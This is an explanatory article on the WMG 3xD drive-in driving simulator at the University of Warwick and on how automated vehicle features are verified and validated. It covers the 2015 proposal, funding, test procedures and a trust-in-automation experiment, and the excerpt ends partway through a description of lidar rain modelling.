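# Paul Jennings and the WMG 3xD simulator for validating intelligent vehicles

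## How automated vehicle features were tested before 2015

Paul Jennings is a physicist and, according to WMG's *Our People*, the Pro-Dean for research at WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick in England. In 2015 he and three colleagues proposed using the 3xD driving simulator to test the automated features that carmakers were adding to their vehicles. A person can drive a real car into the simulator and then along a virtual road. The name is short for "drive-in, driver-in-the-loop, multi-axis driving simulator", and WMG developed it after an award of £3.2 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder.

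Most of the features on sale at the time were driver assistance systems, which help a driver who remains responsible for the driving. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a radar or camera monitors the road ahead, and a controller estimates how soon the car will hit whatever is in front of it and applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Carmakers had built their test methods around driver assistance before the Warwick group made its proposal.

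### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification calls for full braking within half a second of the radar detecting a stopped car, engineers can measure whether the vehicle does that. Validation means checking that the system does what is needed in actual use. A vehicle can meet its specification and still fail validation, because the specification itself may be wrong.

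Gietelink, Ploeg and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a driver information and warning system*, describe a problem with forward collision warning, a feature related closely to emergency braking that sounds an alarm but leaves the braking to the driver. The algorithm warns when the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than a critical distance. Because it considers only motion along the lane, it also warns a driver who approaches a slow lorry intending to pull out late. The software works as programmed, but drivers find it over-cautious and may stop heeding it.

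Gietelink and colleagues cite an American field trial in which a collision warning system produced about two false alarms of this sort per thousand kilometres, and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance to the car in front) about one per 100,000 kilometres. They add that the industry still considered these rates too high. The tolerance is presumably lower still for a system that brakes by itself, because a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a collision with the car behind.

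Carmakers usually arrange development and testing in a "V". On the left arm, engineers write the requirements, then a specification, and then design the individual modules. On the right arm, they test the modules, then the assembled system, then the whole car, checking each against the document at the same level on the left. In practice they repeat the cycle several times. Gietelink and colleagues quote an estimate that verification and validation can account for up to half the cost of developing an automotive control system.

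### Simulation, with more and more real parts

Testing starts with a pure software simulation, called model-in-the-loop, in which the braking logic, the radar, the car and the traffic are all models. The "loop" runs from traffic to sensor to controller to brakes and back to traffic, because a car that brakes changes what its radar will detect next. Once the logic looks sound, engineers compile it into the code that will run in the vehicle and test that code in simulated surroundings, a stage called software-in-the-loop.

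Simulation is fast and cheap, and engineers can test a pedestrian stepping out ten thousand times without anyone getting hurt. It shows whether the logic brakes at the right moment given what the models supply, but it can't expose errors in the models themselves. If a real radar sometimes loses a motorcycle against a crash barrier and the simulated one never does, more runs won't reveal the problem. Gietelink and colleagues thought the tools of 2009 were weak in this respect because they couldn't reliably combine sensor characteristics, vehicle dynamics and complicated traffic. They described PreScan, a newer program with physical models of radar, laser sensors and cameras, as the remedy.

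Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses real components that exchange signals with a simulated environment. Engineers often start with the controller, the electronic unit that decides when to brake, and may then add real brake actuators or a real sensor. They can observe how the controller behaves in real time and inject faults, for instance by corrupting a wheel-speed signal, to see how the brakes respond. They can do this before a prototype car exists. By 2009, manufacturers were using the method extensively for anti-lock brakes and engine control.

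Sensors are the difficult part of a bench test. A radar detects objects by their echoes, so testing a real radar with a simulated car requires an interface that turns the car into a signal the radar can detect. A bench that instead sends the controller a ready-made list of obstacles does not test whether the sensor can find them.

None of these tests involves the driver. In a driver-in-the-loop simulation, the ordinary driving simulator, a person controls the simulated vehicle and experiences the result in real time. For an emergency braking feature, this can show whether drivers respond to the warning or freeze, and whether the intervention annoys them so much that they switch the feature off. Gietelink and colleagues recommend the method for such subjective evaluation and for fine-tuning controller settings. The car's own sensors usually play no part. Stewart Birrell, one of the three colleagues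 who proposed the 3xD with Jennings, complained in *Academic Insight* (2016) that driving simulators had mostly studied how the driver reacts and had neglected how the vehicle's technology performs. Carmakers still rely on the method. *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Vindicator, describes hundreds of volunteers sitting in a Cadillac Lyriq or another GM model in Michigan while the company takes them through simulated hills, roadworks and rain.

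### VeHIL: a car on rollers, with robots for traffic

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is hardware-in-the-loop testing in which the real component is a complete vehicle. Doing this indoors is difficult because a car travelling at 80 km/h quickly reaches the end of the building. TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, avoided this problem in its VeHIL laboratory, a hall 200 metres long and 40 metres wide.

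The solution rests on the fact that a radar measures only where other objects are relative to itself. The test car can therefore stay put, provided everything else moves as it would appear from the driving seat. On a straight road, with vehicle 1 ahead and the test car as vehicle 2, the computer needs only subtraction:

relative position = x₁ − x₂  
relative speed = v₁ − v₂  
relative acceleration = a₁ − a₂

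On a bend it also rotates the result to match the test car's heading. Take an emergency-braking test in which the car, at 80 km/h, comes up behind another doing 50:

1. The test car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a roller bench with a separately driven drum under each wheel. The wheels turn at 80 km/h while the body stays where it is, and the drums load the tyres roughly as a road would.
2. A computer reads the drums, works out how far the car would have travelled, and moves a virtual copy of it by that amount along a virtual road. The simulation updates 100 times a second.
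3. On the same virtual road a simulated car drives ahead at 50 km/h. The computer subtracts one motion from the other and finds the gap closing at 30 km/h.
4. In the hall, a wheeled robot with a car-shaped body and the radar echo of an ordinary passenger car carries out that relative motion. It rolls towards the front of the test car at 30 km/h.
5. The test car's radar detects the robot and the emergency brake cuts in at, say, 8 metres per second squared. The drums slow, the virtual copy slows with them, and the computer has the robot accelerate away from the test car at the same 8 metres per second squared. Then the loop runs again.

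The robot's path depends on what the test car does, so nobody scripts it beforehand. The robot reaches 50 km/h in 2.1 seconds and holds its position to within about ten centimetres. Each wheel can turn almost full circle, because relative motion includes sideways slides that no ordinary car could perform. The staff could run up to 20 tests an hour, including near-collisions, with a supervisory system to prevent actual collisions.

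Gietelink and colleagues used the hall to test SASPENCE, a European system in a Fiat Stilo that advised drivers on safe speed and following distance. They listed eight scenarios, each describing a road situation and how it unfolds, and specified how the system should respond to each. For example, it should give an emergency warning for a dangerous obstacle in the car's path, but no warning for an obstacle ahead that was outside the path.

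Because the car stays still, its accelerometers and yaw sensors register nothing useful, and the drums do not produce the right sideways forces when the front wheels steer. The robots' top speed of 50 km/h is enough for almost all motorway situations but far too low to reproduce two cars meeting head-on on a country road. The hall also lacks the signs and guard rails that clutter radar readings outdoors. Gietelink and colleagues reasonably say that this does not affect a system's basic operation, but they also say that much of the effort in sensor processing goes into filtering out such clutter, so an automatic braking system that worked perfectly in the hall might still brake for a road sign. They had workarounds for some of these gaps, such as computing the missing sensor signals from a vehicle model or projecting a moving road onto a screen in front of the camera.

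VeHIL was not intended as a driving simulator, because a person in the car had no realistic surroundings to drive through. WMG describes the 3xD as a bridge between hardware-in-the-loop and road tests in *Accurate emulation of satellite signals for a full scale vehicle simulator*, a page from the test equipment supplier NI. VeHIL had already filled that gap with a complete car, so the 3xD was not the first machine to do so, although VeHIL offered the driver much less.

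### Test tracks, public roads and the mileage problem

On a test track, the car, its sensors, the tarmac and the weather are real. Only the traffic is staged, typically with a soft dummy vehicle in place of the car ahead. A track test of emergency braking therefore covers the whole process, from the radar echo to the tyres' grip on the road. But engineers can test only the situations they think to stage, and not many of those in a day. Gietelink and colleagues add that test drives are expensive, sometimes unsafe and dependent on the weather, and that their results are hard to reproduce, partly because nobody knows exactly where each vehicle was at each moment.

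Public-road trials involve no simulation. They are the best way to encounter situations that nobody specified in advance, which is why Gietelink and colleagues keep test drives as the final stage of testing. However, engineers cannot control what happens on the road, and the events they care about most are rare, so an emergency braking system may go months without encountering a real emergency.

One might still hope to settle the matter by driving far enough. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile is r. The chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the trial must be so long that a car as bad as r would get through it without a death only 5% of the time. So e^(−rn) = 0.05, which makes rn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, and

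n ≈ 3/r

American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ the formula gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for that, as Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND. And this is the easy case, in which nobody dies and the developer wants to show only that the cars are no worse than people. Other questions cost more, as their results for the same fleet show:

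| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given a trial with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
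| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Google's self-driving fleet, the best known at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death by the end of 2015. Statistically, that record rules out only fatality rates above roughly 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the rate for human drivers.

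The years in the table depend on the size of the fleet. Three thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months but would still need 17 years to cover 11 billion. A company with 3,000 cars in traffic has already made the decision that the test was meant to inform. Mileage can also provide evidence about more common events such as injuries, as the right-hand columns show. A harder problem is that the reasoning assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who thinks the RAND conclusion is right, points this out in a post to an engineers' mailing list quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Developers change their software all the time, and after a substantial change it is unclear how many of the old miles still count.

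Kalra and Paddock published in April 2016, eleven months after the Warwick group presented its simulator at a conference, so their numbers cannot have prompted the proposal. They list the Warwick paper among the alternatives to road mileage. WMG later used their figure of 11 billion miles in *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies*, a 2022 account of research under Jennings, to argue that distance alone cannot establish safety.

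### Software that learns, and software that varies

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) considered the car's internal workings, which the mileage argument leaves out, and examined how well the V model would work for self-driving vehicles. They identified five difficulties: the absence of a driver, complex requirements, algorithms that do not behave identically each time, algorithms that learn from examples, and the need to keep operating after a fault.

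The industry's way of grading risk relies partly on having a driver. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) explains that under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, engineers weigh how severe a failure would be, how likely it is, and how far someone could control the situation. If an emergency braking system fails to act, the driver can still press the pedal, but engineers can't count on that in a vehicle without a driver.

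Machine learning undermines verification. A conventional emergency brake follows a written rule, such as a critical distance, and a tester can check the car against it. A neural network that detects pedestrians learns its rule from thousands of labelled pictures. No document states what a pedestrian looks like, so the test at the top of the V has no corresponding requirement to check against. The network may do well on every picture the engineers have and still fail on a person in an unusual coat, and retraining it to fix that error can introduce others.

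Engineers also cannot assume that a car that passes a test once will pass it again, because its behaviour can vary from run to run. Some planning software chooses among possible paths partly at random, and small differences in timing between processors can change a decision. The car may then stop for the dummy in one run and clip it in the next, even with the track laid out identically. Engineers therefore have to repeat each scenario many times to estimate how often the car fails, although this does not supply the missing specification. Simulation suits this work because repeats are easier to run there than on a track.

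Koopman and Wagner mostly suggested measures outside the test laboratory. They favoured releasing vehicles in stages, under restricted conditions at first, and pairing the complicated driving software with a simpler safety function that engineers could check by existing methods. They also suggested injecting faults to reach rare cases sooner, which hardware-in-the-loop benches could already do.

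## The 2015 argument and the design of the simulator

A year before Koopman and Wagner published their list of difficulties, the Warwick group had proposed a remedy inside the laboratory. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying a gap in existing validation methodologies for intelligent automotive systems*, compared some of the existing test methods and put forward the 3xD as a new platform. They presented the paper in Seoul at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, which opened on 28 June 2015. Their abstract sets out an argument with five premises:

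1. Automated features began as a comfort and have become a way of preventing accidents. They might eventually lead to fully autonomous vehicles.
2. Driver error causes most accidents on British roads, so driverless vehicles would be a benefit.
3. Automation makes validation harder, because engineers have to validate the system in all scenarios.
4. Research organisations and manufacturers have developed various methods, but the industry has no standardised process.
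5. The 3xD meets most of the requirements of a general testing method. It is non-invasive, it accepts any production or prototype vehicle, and it provides an immersive wireless environment.

They concluded that the industry could develop a standardised process on a platform like the 3xD, which would save the cost of running many different processes and give customers more confidence. "Non-invasive" presumably means that engineers can test a car without taking it apart.

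Khastgir and his colleagues compared testing methods by the quality of their results and by how easy they are to carry out. These criteria often conflict, because tests on public roads are the most realistic but also the hardest to run and repeat.

The same four people had presented a companion paper, *Development of a drive-in driver-in-the-loop fully immersive driving simulator* (2015), at the Vehicular Technology Conference in Glasgow that May. They described the 3xD as a standard platform for virtual verification and validation, and wanted engineers to use it early in development, which they called front loading. They thought some new technologies had been slow to win mass acceptance because engineers lacked a proper simulation environment to test them in. One of the main subjects of study would be whether drivers accepted automated features.

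In the Glasgow paper, Khastgir and colleagues considered drive-in access on this scale the first of its kind. The simulator had to communicate with whatever vehicle arrived, so they emphasised modular software that engineers could reconfigure. In a modular design, engineers can rewrite the part that exchanges signals with a particular car without changing the virtual roads and traffic.

### From a missing standard to a new machine

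The argument's weak step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion, because the lack of a standard process doesn't show that a new facility can supply one. A standard has to specify which scenarios to run, how to describe them so that two laboratories run the same thing, what to measure and what counts as a pass. A simulator is a place to run the tests. WMG itself later divided testing into five stages: creating scenarios, putting them into a suitable format, storing them for others to use, executing them, and using the results to evaluate safety. The 3xD is mainly for the fourth stage, so two carmakers could both use it and still choose different scenarios and pass marks.

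One simulator also cannot test more than a small fraction of "all scenarios". It has to run in real time because there is a person in the car. The 275 million miles that would take Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars 12.5 years would take a single simulator 1,250 years at the same speed. Nobody at Warwick proposed using it that way. Engineers could test only the situations that matter, but most of the difficulty would then lie in choosing those situations, which the simulator does not do.

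The simulator's novelty is also somewhat at odds with its use as a standard test. Engineers trust a standard test partly because different laboratories get the same answer from it, and nobody can check that with a machine that exists in one place. Other companies would have to build their own or take their prototypes to Warwick. A rival manufacturer might well hesitate to take an unreleased car there, because WMG intended the simulator for the National Automotive Innovation Centre, a £150 million building on the university campus where Jaguar Land Rover (2015) planned to put 600 engineers, researchers and technologists.

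The comparison of methods also has a timing problem. In the University of Warwick's press release *WMG tests driverless pods with laser scan of Coventry roads*, dated 3 February 2016, Jennings refers to a simulator "we have just installed". The papers came out the previous summer, so the group could not yet have judged the finished simulator by its results. It was comparing its own design with methods that already had a record. That is normal for a conference paper introducing a new facility, but it means the fifth premise is a forecast, as are the savings and the gain in customer confidence.

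The premise about driver error matters less, because the case for better validation does not depend on it. Automation removes drivers' mistakes, but an automated system can make others, so knowing the share of accidents that drivers cause is not enough to work out how many automation would prevent.

### The money and the people

The simulator's funding came before the published argument for it. *WMG gets £7m funding for robotics and intelligent vehicle research*, a news report apparently from 2013, describes an award of more than £7 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and private companies for work on "The Smart and Connected Vehicle". The plan included a "multi-sensory virtual real-world environment" in which vehicle systems would learn how drivers behave, help them save fuel and take over monotonous tasks. The University of Warwick's *Warwick Manufacturing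 Group joins revolutionary new robotic and autonomous systems network* (2015) gives almost the same description and adds that the 3xD would underpin the research. So the £3.2 million for the simulator was very probably the public share of the earlier award. The exact value of the grant was £3,148,000, according to the university's *Accelerating the deployment of automated driving technologies through advanced testing*, part of its submission to a national assessment of research.

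The £4.2 million announced in March 2015 is best understood as the budget for the simulator and its first research. *WMG secures £4.2m for unique new automotive simulator* reported that month that the sum combined an EPSRC grant with £1 million from industry, and The Engineer's *UK team awarded £4.2m to develop world leading driving simulator* gave the same figures. Both articles give the impression that all the money was for building the simulator, but the University of Warwick explained in a July 2015 release that the industry money was for starting research projects, led by research students working inside Jaguar Land Rover. Duff (2016), in *New simulator to combat hacking in connected and autonomous cars*, puts the simulator at £2.1 million, which may be the price of the equipment alone.

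Some of the projects planned in March 2015 had little to do with proving that a vehicle was safe. Researchers intended to study "self-learning" cars that would set a familiar satnav destination, recognise regular passengers or adapt to the driver's mood. Others would work on protecting cars from cyber attack. The validation argument seems to have developed around a simulator that already had funding for broader purposes, which may be why the design at first did more for drivers and wireless signals than for radar.

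Several people deserve credit for this work. Siddartha Khastgir was the first author of both papers, and Jennings, who led WMG's research on intelligent vehicles, was the last. Birrell writes that he and Gunwant Dhadyalla, WMG's principal engineer, "set about developing" the simulator. They settled on three key components: access for any vehicle, a room for emulating radio signals, and a highly realistic driving environment.

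Jennings's stated hopes were broader than the papers' argument. In March 2015 he looked forward to understanding smart and connected vehicles better in a safe virtual environment, and to helping industrial partners introduce the technology sooner. He expected the technology to reduce congestion and improve safety and comfort. In February 2016 he described the drive-in access and the recreated wireless environment as probably new for such an advanced simulator. At the launch he told the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) that researchers have no control over what happens on real roads, and that the simulator would let them "bridge the gap between virtual and real-world testing" and learn how people respond to the technology. He does not mention a standard process for the industry in any of these remarks.

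### A car inside a screen inside a cage

The car stands inside a cylindrical screen eight metres across. Dhadyalla told Duff that they had chosen the size "so we can get a Range Rover in". Eight high-definition projectors cover the full 360 degrees, so the driver also sees virtual traffic in the mirrors. Hydraulic actuators move the car to suggest acceleration, braking and cornering, and loudspeakers provide surround sound. The simulator reproduces 30 miles of real roads in and around Coventry, which the team recorded with a laser scanner. Engineers can add pedestrians, dogs and cyclists and vary how they behave.

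WMG planned to keep one car permanently in place for many tests. For others, a visiting vehicle would drive in and connect to the simulator through what the trade publication Traffic Technology Today called an umbilical connection. The 3xD also has a desktop version, which lets two people drive in the same virtual environment and meet each other in traffic.

The whole room is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Engineers can surround the car with artificial radio signals without interference from real transmitters and without disrupting receivers nearby. According to Dhadyalla's account for NI, three racks of instruments hold two signal generators and two transceivers, which can produce satellite navigation, AM, FM, digital radio and 4G signals at the same time. The software has a separate module for each kind of signal, and the modules pass messages to one another,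 so engineers can change the simulated phone network without changing the satellite signals. The Glasgow paper had recommended a similar modular design for the whole simulator.

### Losing GPS at a junction

Dhadyalla gives the loss of satellite signals in a city as an example of what the simulator can test. A GPS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive and multiplies the time by the speed of light. Because its own clock is slightly wrong, every measurement is out by the same amount:

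measured distance to a satellite = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. A delay of ten billionths of a second corresponds to a distance of three metres. To place a stationary car at a virtual junction, the radio equipment has to send the car's receiver signals with the same delays they would have at the real junction.

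Suppose the engineers want to know what happens when the signal disappears just before a turning. A test would go roughly like this:

1. In a scenario editor, an engineer lays out the junction with its buildings, signs and other traffic.
2. The driver approaches on the screen. The driving software calculates the virtual car's position and speed and passes them over a network link to the radio emulator.
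3. The emulator works out where the satellites would be in the sky above that position. It generates their combined signal and transmits it through the air to the car.
4. The car's own navigation system receives the signal and shows the car approaching the junction.
5. As the virtual buildings close in, the software weakens the signal and removes satellites. An operator can also do this by hand. Once fewer than four remain, the receiver can no longer solve for all its unknowns. The navigation system may hold its last position, estimate a new one from the car's speed, or give up on the route.
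6. The driver sees the turning but gets a late instruction or none at all, and may brake, guess or drive past.
7. The simulator picks up the driver's steering and pedal movements and moves the virtual car accordingly. The projected road changes, the actuators move the real car, and the new position goes back to the emulator. When the buildings thin out the satellites return, and engineers can time how long the navigation takes to recover.

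The connection to the car has to work in both directions. Unreal Engine's *Meet the hybrid real-time simulator for testing autonomous vehicles* describes a later version of the software, in which the team read the throttle position from the car's internal network and sent back values for the speedometer. Sending data to the car matters in the fifth step because the car is stationary, so a navigation system that falls back on vehicle speed needs the simulator to supply a speed that agrees with the screen.

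Dhadyalla reports that WMG had joined the driving software and the emulator into one closed loop and had varied signal strength and satellite visibility with the scenery. This is good evidence that the central mechanism worked, though he gives no measurements of how a vehicle or a driver coped. He mentions that reflections differ between kinds of road, but he leaves the detailed emulation of how signals travel to further research. City buildings reflect satellite signals as well as blocking them, and a reflected signal arrives late, so the receiver may calculate a wrong position instead of reporting that it has none. A car that handled missing satellites well in the 3xD might therefore still tell its driver to turn into the wrong street.

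He also outlines a test of cars that send each other radio messages. A virtual car merges in front of the real one and brakes. Outside the room, engineers use a cable to feed a real communication unit the satellite signals that the virtual car would receive. The unit calculates the virtual car's position from these signals and broadcasts a message to the real car's own communication unit. The real car can then brake or take avoiding action.

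### What worked in 2016

Ralf Speth, chief executive of Jaguar Land Rover, launched the simulator at its temporary home, WMG's International Manufacturing Centre. *Adaptable vehicle simulator unveiled at University of Warwick* (2016) first appeared in the Coventry Observer on 10 July, so the launch took place in early July or shortly before.

The best evidence of the simulator's condition comes from Duff, a motoring journalist who drove it that month. He sat in an old Range Rover Evoque that had served as a development car and followed a queue of traffic around virtual Coventry. When a traffic light turned red, he more or less deliberately hit the car in front. The screen froze and the operators had to reset it. So the projection, the traffic and the motion system all worked. Duff found the graphics less polished than a good video game's, and he felt sick because his eyes and inner ears gave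 conflicting signals about whether he was moving. Such sickness could distort research on driver acceptance, since people who feel ill may drive differently or blame the feature under test. He also noticed that the designers had not aimed for realistic handling, which makes the simulator poorly suited to studying a swerve at the limit of the tyres' grip.

The Evoque was already in the simulator, so his drive does not show that any car could be connected. Traffic Technology Today wrote that the simulator "will" offer drive-in access. An eight-metre screen leaves room for most cars, but exchanging signals with each of them is harder, as the Glasgow paper had recognised.

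Sources differ on whether the simulator's wireless functions already worked. In its launch release, the University of Warwick described a "wireless world", with lost GPS or 4G signals and simulated cyber attacks, as an aim. The Coventry Observer reported it as something the simulator could already do. Carsten Maple, who directed WMG's cyber security research, told Duff that his team were "going to do" research with an attacker in the loop, for instance by imitating a mobile phone mast and watching how a car reacted when it tried to connect. Dhadyalla's report of the working GPS loop is undated, so it doesn't show how much of this was ready in July.

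Birrell wrote in September that the team were still working on emulating radar so that they could test systems such as adaptive cruise control. As in bench tests, the difficulty is that a projected lorry returns no radar echo. The nearest object ahead from the middle of the room is a screen about four metres away. At the launch, the university was still promising to develop ways of validating radar, laser, camera and ultrasonic sensors.

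For automatic emergency braking, this left a large part of the system untested. With suitable access to the car's controls, researchers could make the simulated car brake and study how the driver reacted, but they could not find out whether the car's own radar would have detected the lorry. Gietelink and colleagues had been able to test that kind of detection seven years earlier with a robot in a hall.

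## What was done in the simulator from 2016

Researchers could use the 3xD to study people before they could use it to test radar, and the most detailed experiment published from it is about trust in self-driving cars. *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) examined how people's trust changes when someone explains the car's limits to them. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, because people who trust a system too much will use it beyond its limits and people who trust it too little will leave it off when it would help.

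### Five hazards and a stop button

The researchers recruited 56 licensed drivers. Simulator sickness and technical faults stopped eight of them, so 48 finished. Each sat in the front passenger seat of a Range Rover Evoque cab, fixed inside the screen, while the simulated car drove itself around a copy of the Warwick campus at 10 to 30 mph. They held a stop button, which they could press at any time to apply the emergency brakes and press again to let the car continue.

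Everyone took two rides of up to about ten minutes. A complete ride contained five hazards:

- a pedestrian suddenly changes direction and walks in front of the car
- the car accelerates towards a roundabout when it should brake
- another vehicle comes out of a side road into the car's path
- the car joins a roundabout without giving way
- in fog or rain, the car fails to detect traffic lights in time

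The low-capability system could deal with one of the five by itself and the high-capability system with four, so passengers had to step in four times with the first and once with the second. Twenty-one people rode twice with the low-capability system, and 12 rode twice with the high-capability system. Before their second ride, a researcher read them a script about the system's limits. One script explained that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-grade camera, and that such cameras lose objects in fog or against a bright sky. The researchers gave reasons as well as rules because they hoped people would then foresee problems the script hadn't mentioned. The other 15 participants, a control group, heard no explanation and rode once with each system. About half of them started with the low-capability one.

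Nobody can get hurt in a simulated crash, so the researchers used a points game to create some risk. Passengers earned one point for each second of automated driving and 200 for stopping the car when it couldn't handle the situation. They lost 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

After each ride, participants rated two kinds of trust on a scale from 0 to 100%. "Trust in the system" meant confidence in its capabilities, while "trust with the system" meant knowing its limitations and being able to work around them. The average results were:

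| | Low capability, before explanation | Low capability, after | High capability, before explanation | High capability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| Trust with the system | 49.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Unnecessary stops per person | 0.47 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Accidents per person | 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The increase in trust in the system is far larger than chance would explain (p = 0.000002). The increase in trust with the system is less certain (p = 0.065), and some participants complained that the car gave them no warnings. Khastgir and colleagues thought real-time information from the car would help more with this kind of trust.

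A crash ended the ride, so the accident figures are the share of people who crashed. All 21 people in the low-capability group crashed on their first ride, and eight crashed on their second. Most accidents happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all. In the high-capability group, the changes in stops and accidents were small enough to be due to chance.

### Informed safety

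Khastgir and colleagues used these results to develop the idea of "informed safety", which means telling drivers how a system works and where its safe limits lie, so that they trust it to an appropriate degree. A dealer could explain this before the sale with a virtual tour of the car, or the car's displays could show it on the road. Because the low-capability group made many more unnecessary stops after the briefing, the researchers did not recommend selling poor systems with good explanations.

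The idea is sensible and the fall in crashes is encouraging, but the trust ratings are doubtful evidence of calibration. After the explanation, people rated their trust at 65.4% for a system that handled one hazard in five and 70.5% for a system that handled four in five. If their trust had become better calibrated, they should have rated the worse system well below the better one, but the gap shrank from about 22 points before the explanation to about 5 after it.

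Khastgir and colleagues conclude that capability no longer influenced trust once people had the explanation. They rely on a test of whether trust rose by different amounts in the two groups, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). This does not show that the final levels of trust were equal, and a group of 12 is too small to establish that.

The ratings can be read more charitably, because the researchers had told participants that trust in a system means "it does what it says on the box". Someone who had just heard that the camera fails in fog, and then saw it fail in fog, could reasonably give it a high mark. But then the rating measures how accurate the briefing was, and people could give a car full marks without being willing to ride in it.

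The explained ride always came second, which is also a problem. By then everyone in the low-capability group had crashed once, and people who have just crashed may well press the button sooner even without a briefing. The researchers included the control group to rule out an effect of experience, and its average trust did not change detectably between rides. But its members changed systems between rides, so nobody in the study rode with the same system twice without an explanation.

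The control group, with 15 members, was probably too small to establish whether experience had an effect. It showed no detectable difference in trust between the two systems, although the other groups had differed by 22 points on their first rides. If the comparison missed a difference that large, it could also have missed an effect of experience.

The low-capability group's unnecessary stops increased from 0.47 on the first ride to 2.67 on the second, partly because the second rides were longer. All of the first rides ended early in a crash, which left less time to press the button by mistake, whereas 13 of the 21 players avoided a crash on the second. A rate per minute would have been a fairer measure. The scoring also encouraged players to press the button when in doubt, because the penalty for one crash was as large as that for 50 unnecessary stops.

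The experiment tested people's responses to scripted automation. It did not use any carmaker's radar, camera or controller, and nobody drove a car into the simulator for it. The researchers classed the automation as Level 4 on the SAE scale, at which a car should not need a passenger to intervene, yet their low-capability version needed intervention four times in ten minutes. The experiment was still a good use of the simulator for driver-in-the-loop research, since nobody could safely stage those five hazards on a real road with members of the public in the car.

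### Driverless pods and cyber attacks

Two projects announced in 2016 were meant to use the 3xD for more technical work. INTACT (Innovative Testing of Autonomous Control Techniques) paired WMG with RDM Group, a Coventry company that made small driverless passenger vehicles called pods. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded the project. RDM's chairman, David Keene, said in the University of Warwick's announcement that the simulator would speed up testing and help engineers decide where to put the pods' sensors.

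The outcome is known mainly from the company. *Driverless pods company close to taking poll position in a global race*, a page from Aurrigo, RDM's pod business, estimates that WMG's simulator and test methods brought the pod to market two years earlier than would otherwise have been possible. It also reports a 15% reduction in the cost of the pods. Both figures may be right, but the two years depend on a guess about what would have happened without WMG. The test results do not appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell which scenarios were tested or how often the pod failed. It is also unclear whether engineers put a real pod inside the screen or only simulated one.

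The other project, UK CITE (Connected Intelligent Transport Environment), had £7.1 million to equip more than 40 miles of roads in and around Coventry with radio links between vehicles and roadside equipment. WMG led the work on cyber security. According to the University of Warwick's *WMG part of £7 million UK CITE project*, researchers would use the 3xD to replicate attacks and system weaknesses safely and repeatably. The simulator's metal cage made it suitable for this work.

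CIE Online's *UK CITE consortium concludes development of connected and autonomous vehicle test environment* later reported that the project had finished its roadside installation and cyber security testing, and had demonstrated connected Jaguar Land Rover cars on the road. However, results from attacks staged in the 3xD do not seem to have been published. The University of Warwick's *Cyber security of Connected Autonomous Vehicles trialled* describes real-world security trials of four innovations from a different project, PETRAS, so it does not show what the simulator could do.

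### The rebuild in Unreal Engine

An outside company wrote the simulator's original graphics software. About four years after building the 3xD, WMG replaced that software with Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. In an article published by Unreal Engine, WMG project engineer Juan Pablo Espineira said WMG switched because the old graphics were not realistic enough for some tests and its engineers could not easily change the software. The second problem matters more for the 2015 proposal, which had depended on software that engineers could reconfigure for each visiting car.

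The simulator's eight projectors produce one continuous picture, which is too much work for a single computer, so WMG gave each projector its own computer running a copy of the virtual world. A separate master copy controls the others, and a tool called nDisplay keeps them synchronised. Without synchronisation, a lorry passing from one projector's part of the screen to the next would jump or briefly appear in two places.

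The two-way link to the real car runs through the car's internal network, the CAN (Controller Area Network). Carmakers define many of the network's messages themselves, so engineers connecting an unfamiliar model first have to find out what its messages mean. Espineira told Unreal Engine that "we can drive any vehicle inside, connect it to the system". This claim is stronger than the promises of 2016, but it comes from the simulator's own team, and published tests of visiting cars are hard to find.

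Espineira also built radar and lidar models inside the game engine. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after a time Δt, the object is at a distance

z = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. In the simulated version, the software draws a straight line for each beam and finds the first object it hits. WMG engineers then added rain, which both weakens the beam and sends back false echoes of its own. For each beam the software works roughly as follows:

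1. It calculates the average number of raindrops in a cubic metre of air from the rainfall rate. The formula gives about 890 drops larger than half a millimetre at 10 mm of rain an hour, and about 1,800 at 50 mm.
2. It multiplies this by the volume of the beam to get μ, the average number of drops in the beam's path. A beam one centimetre wide and 50 metres long meets about 3.5 drops in the lighter rain.
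3. The chance of exactly n drops is e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!, and the software uses this distribution to decide what the beam meets.
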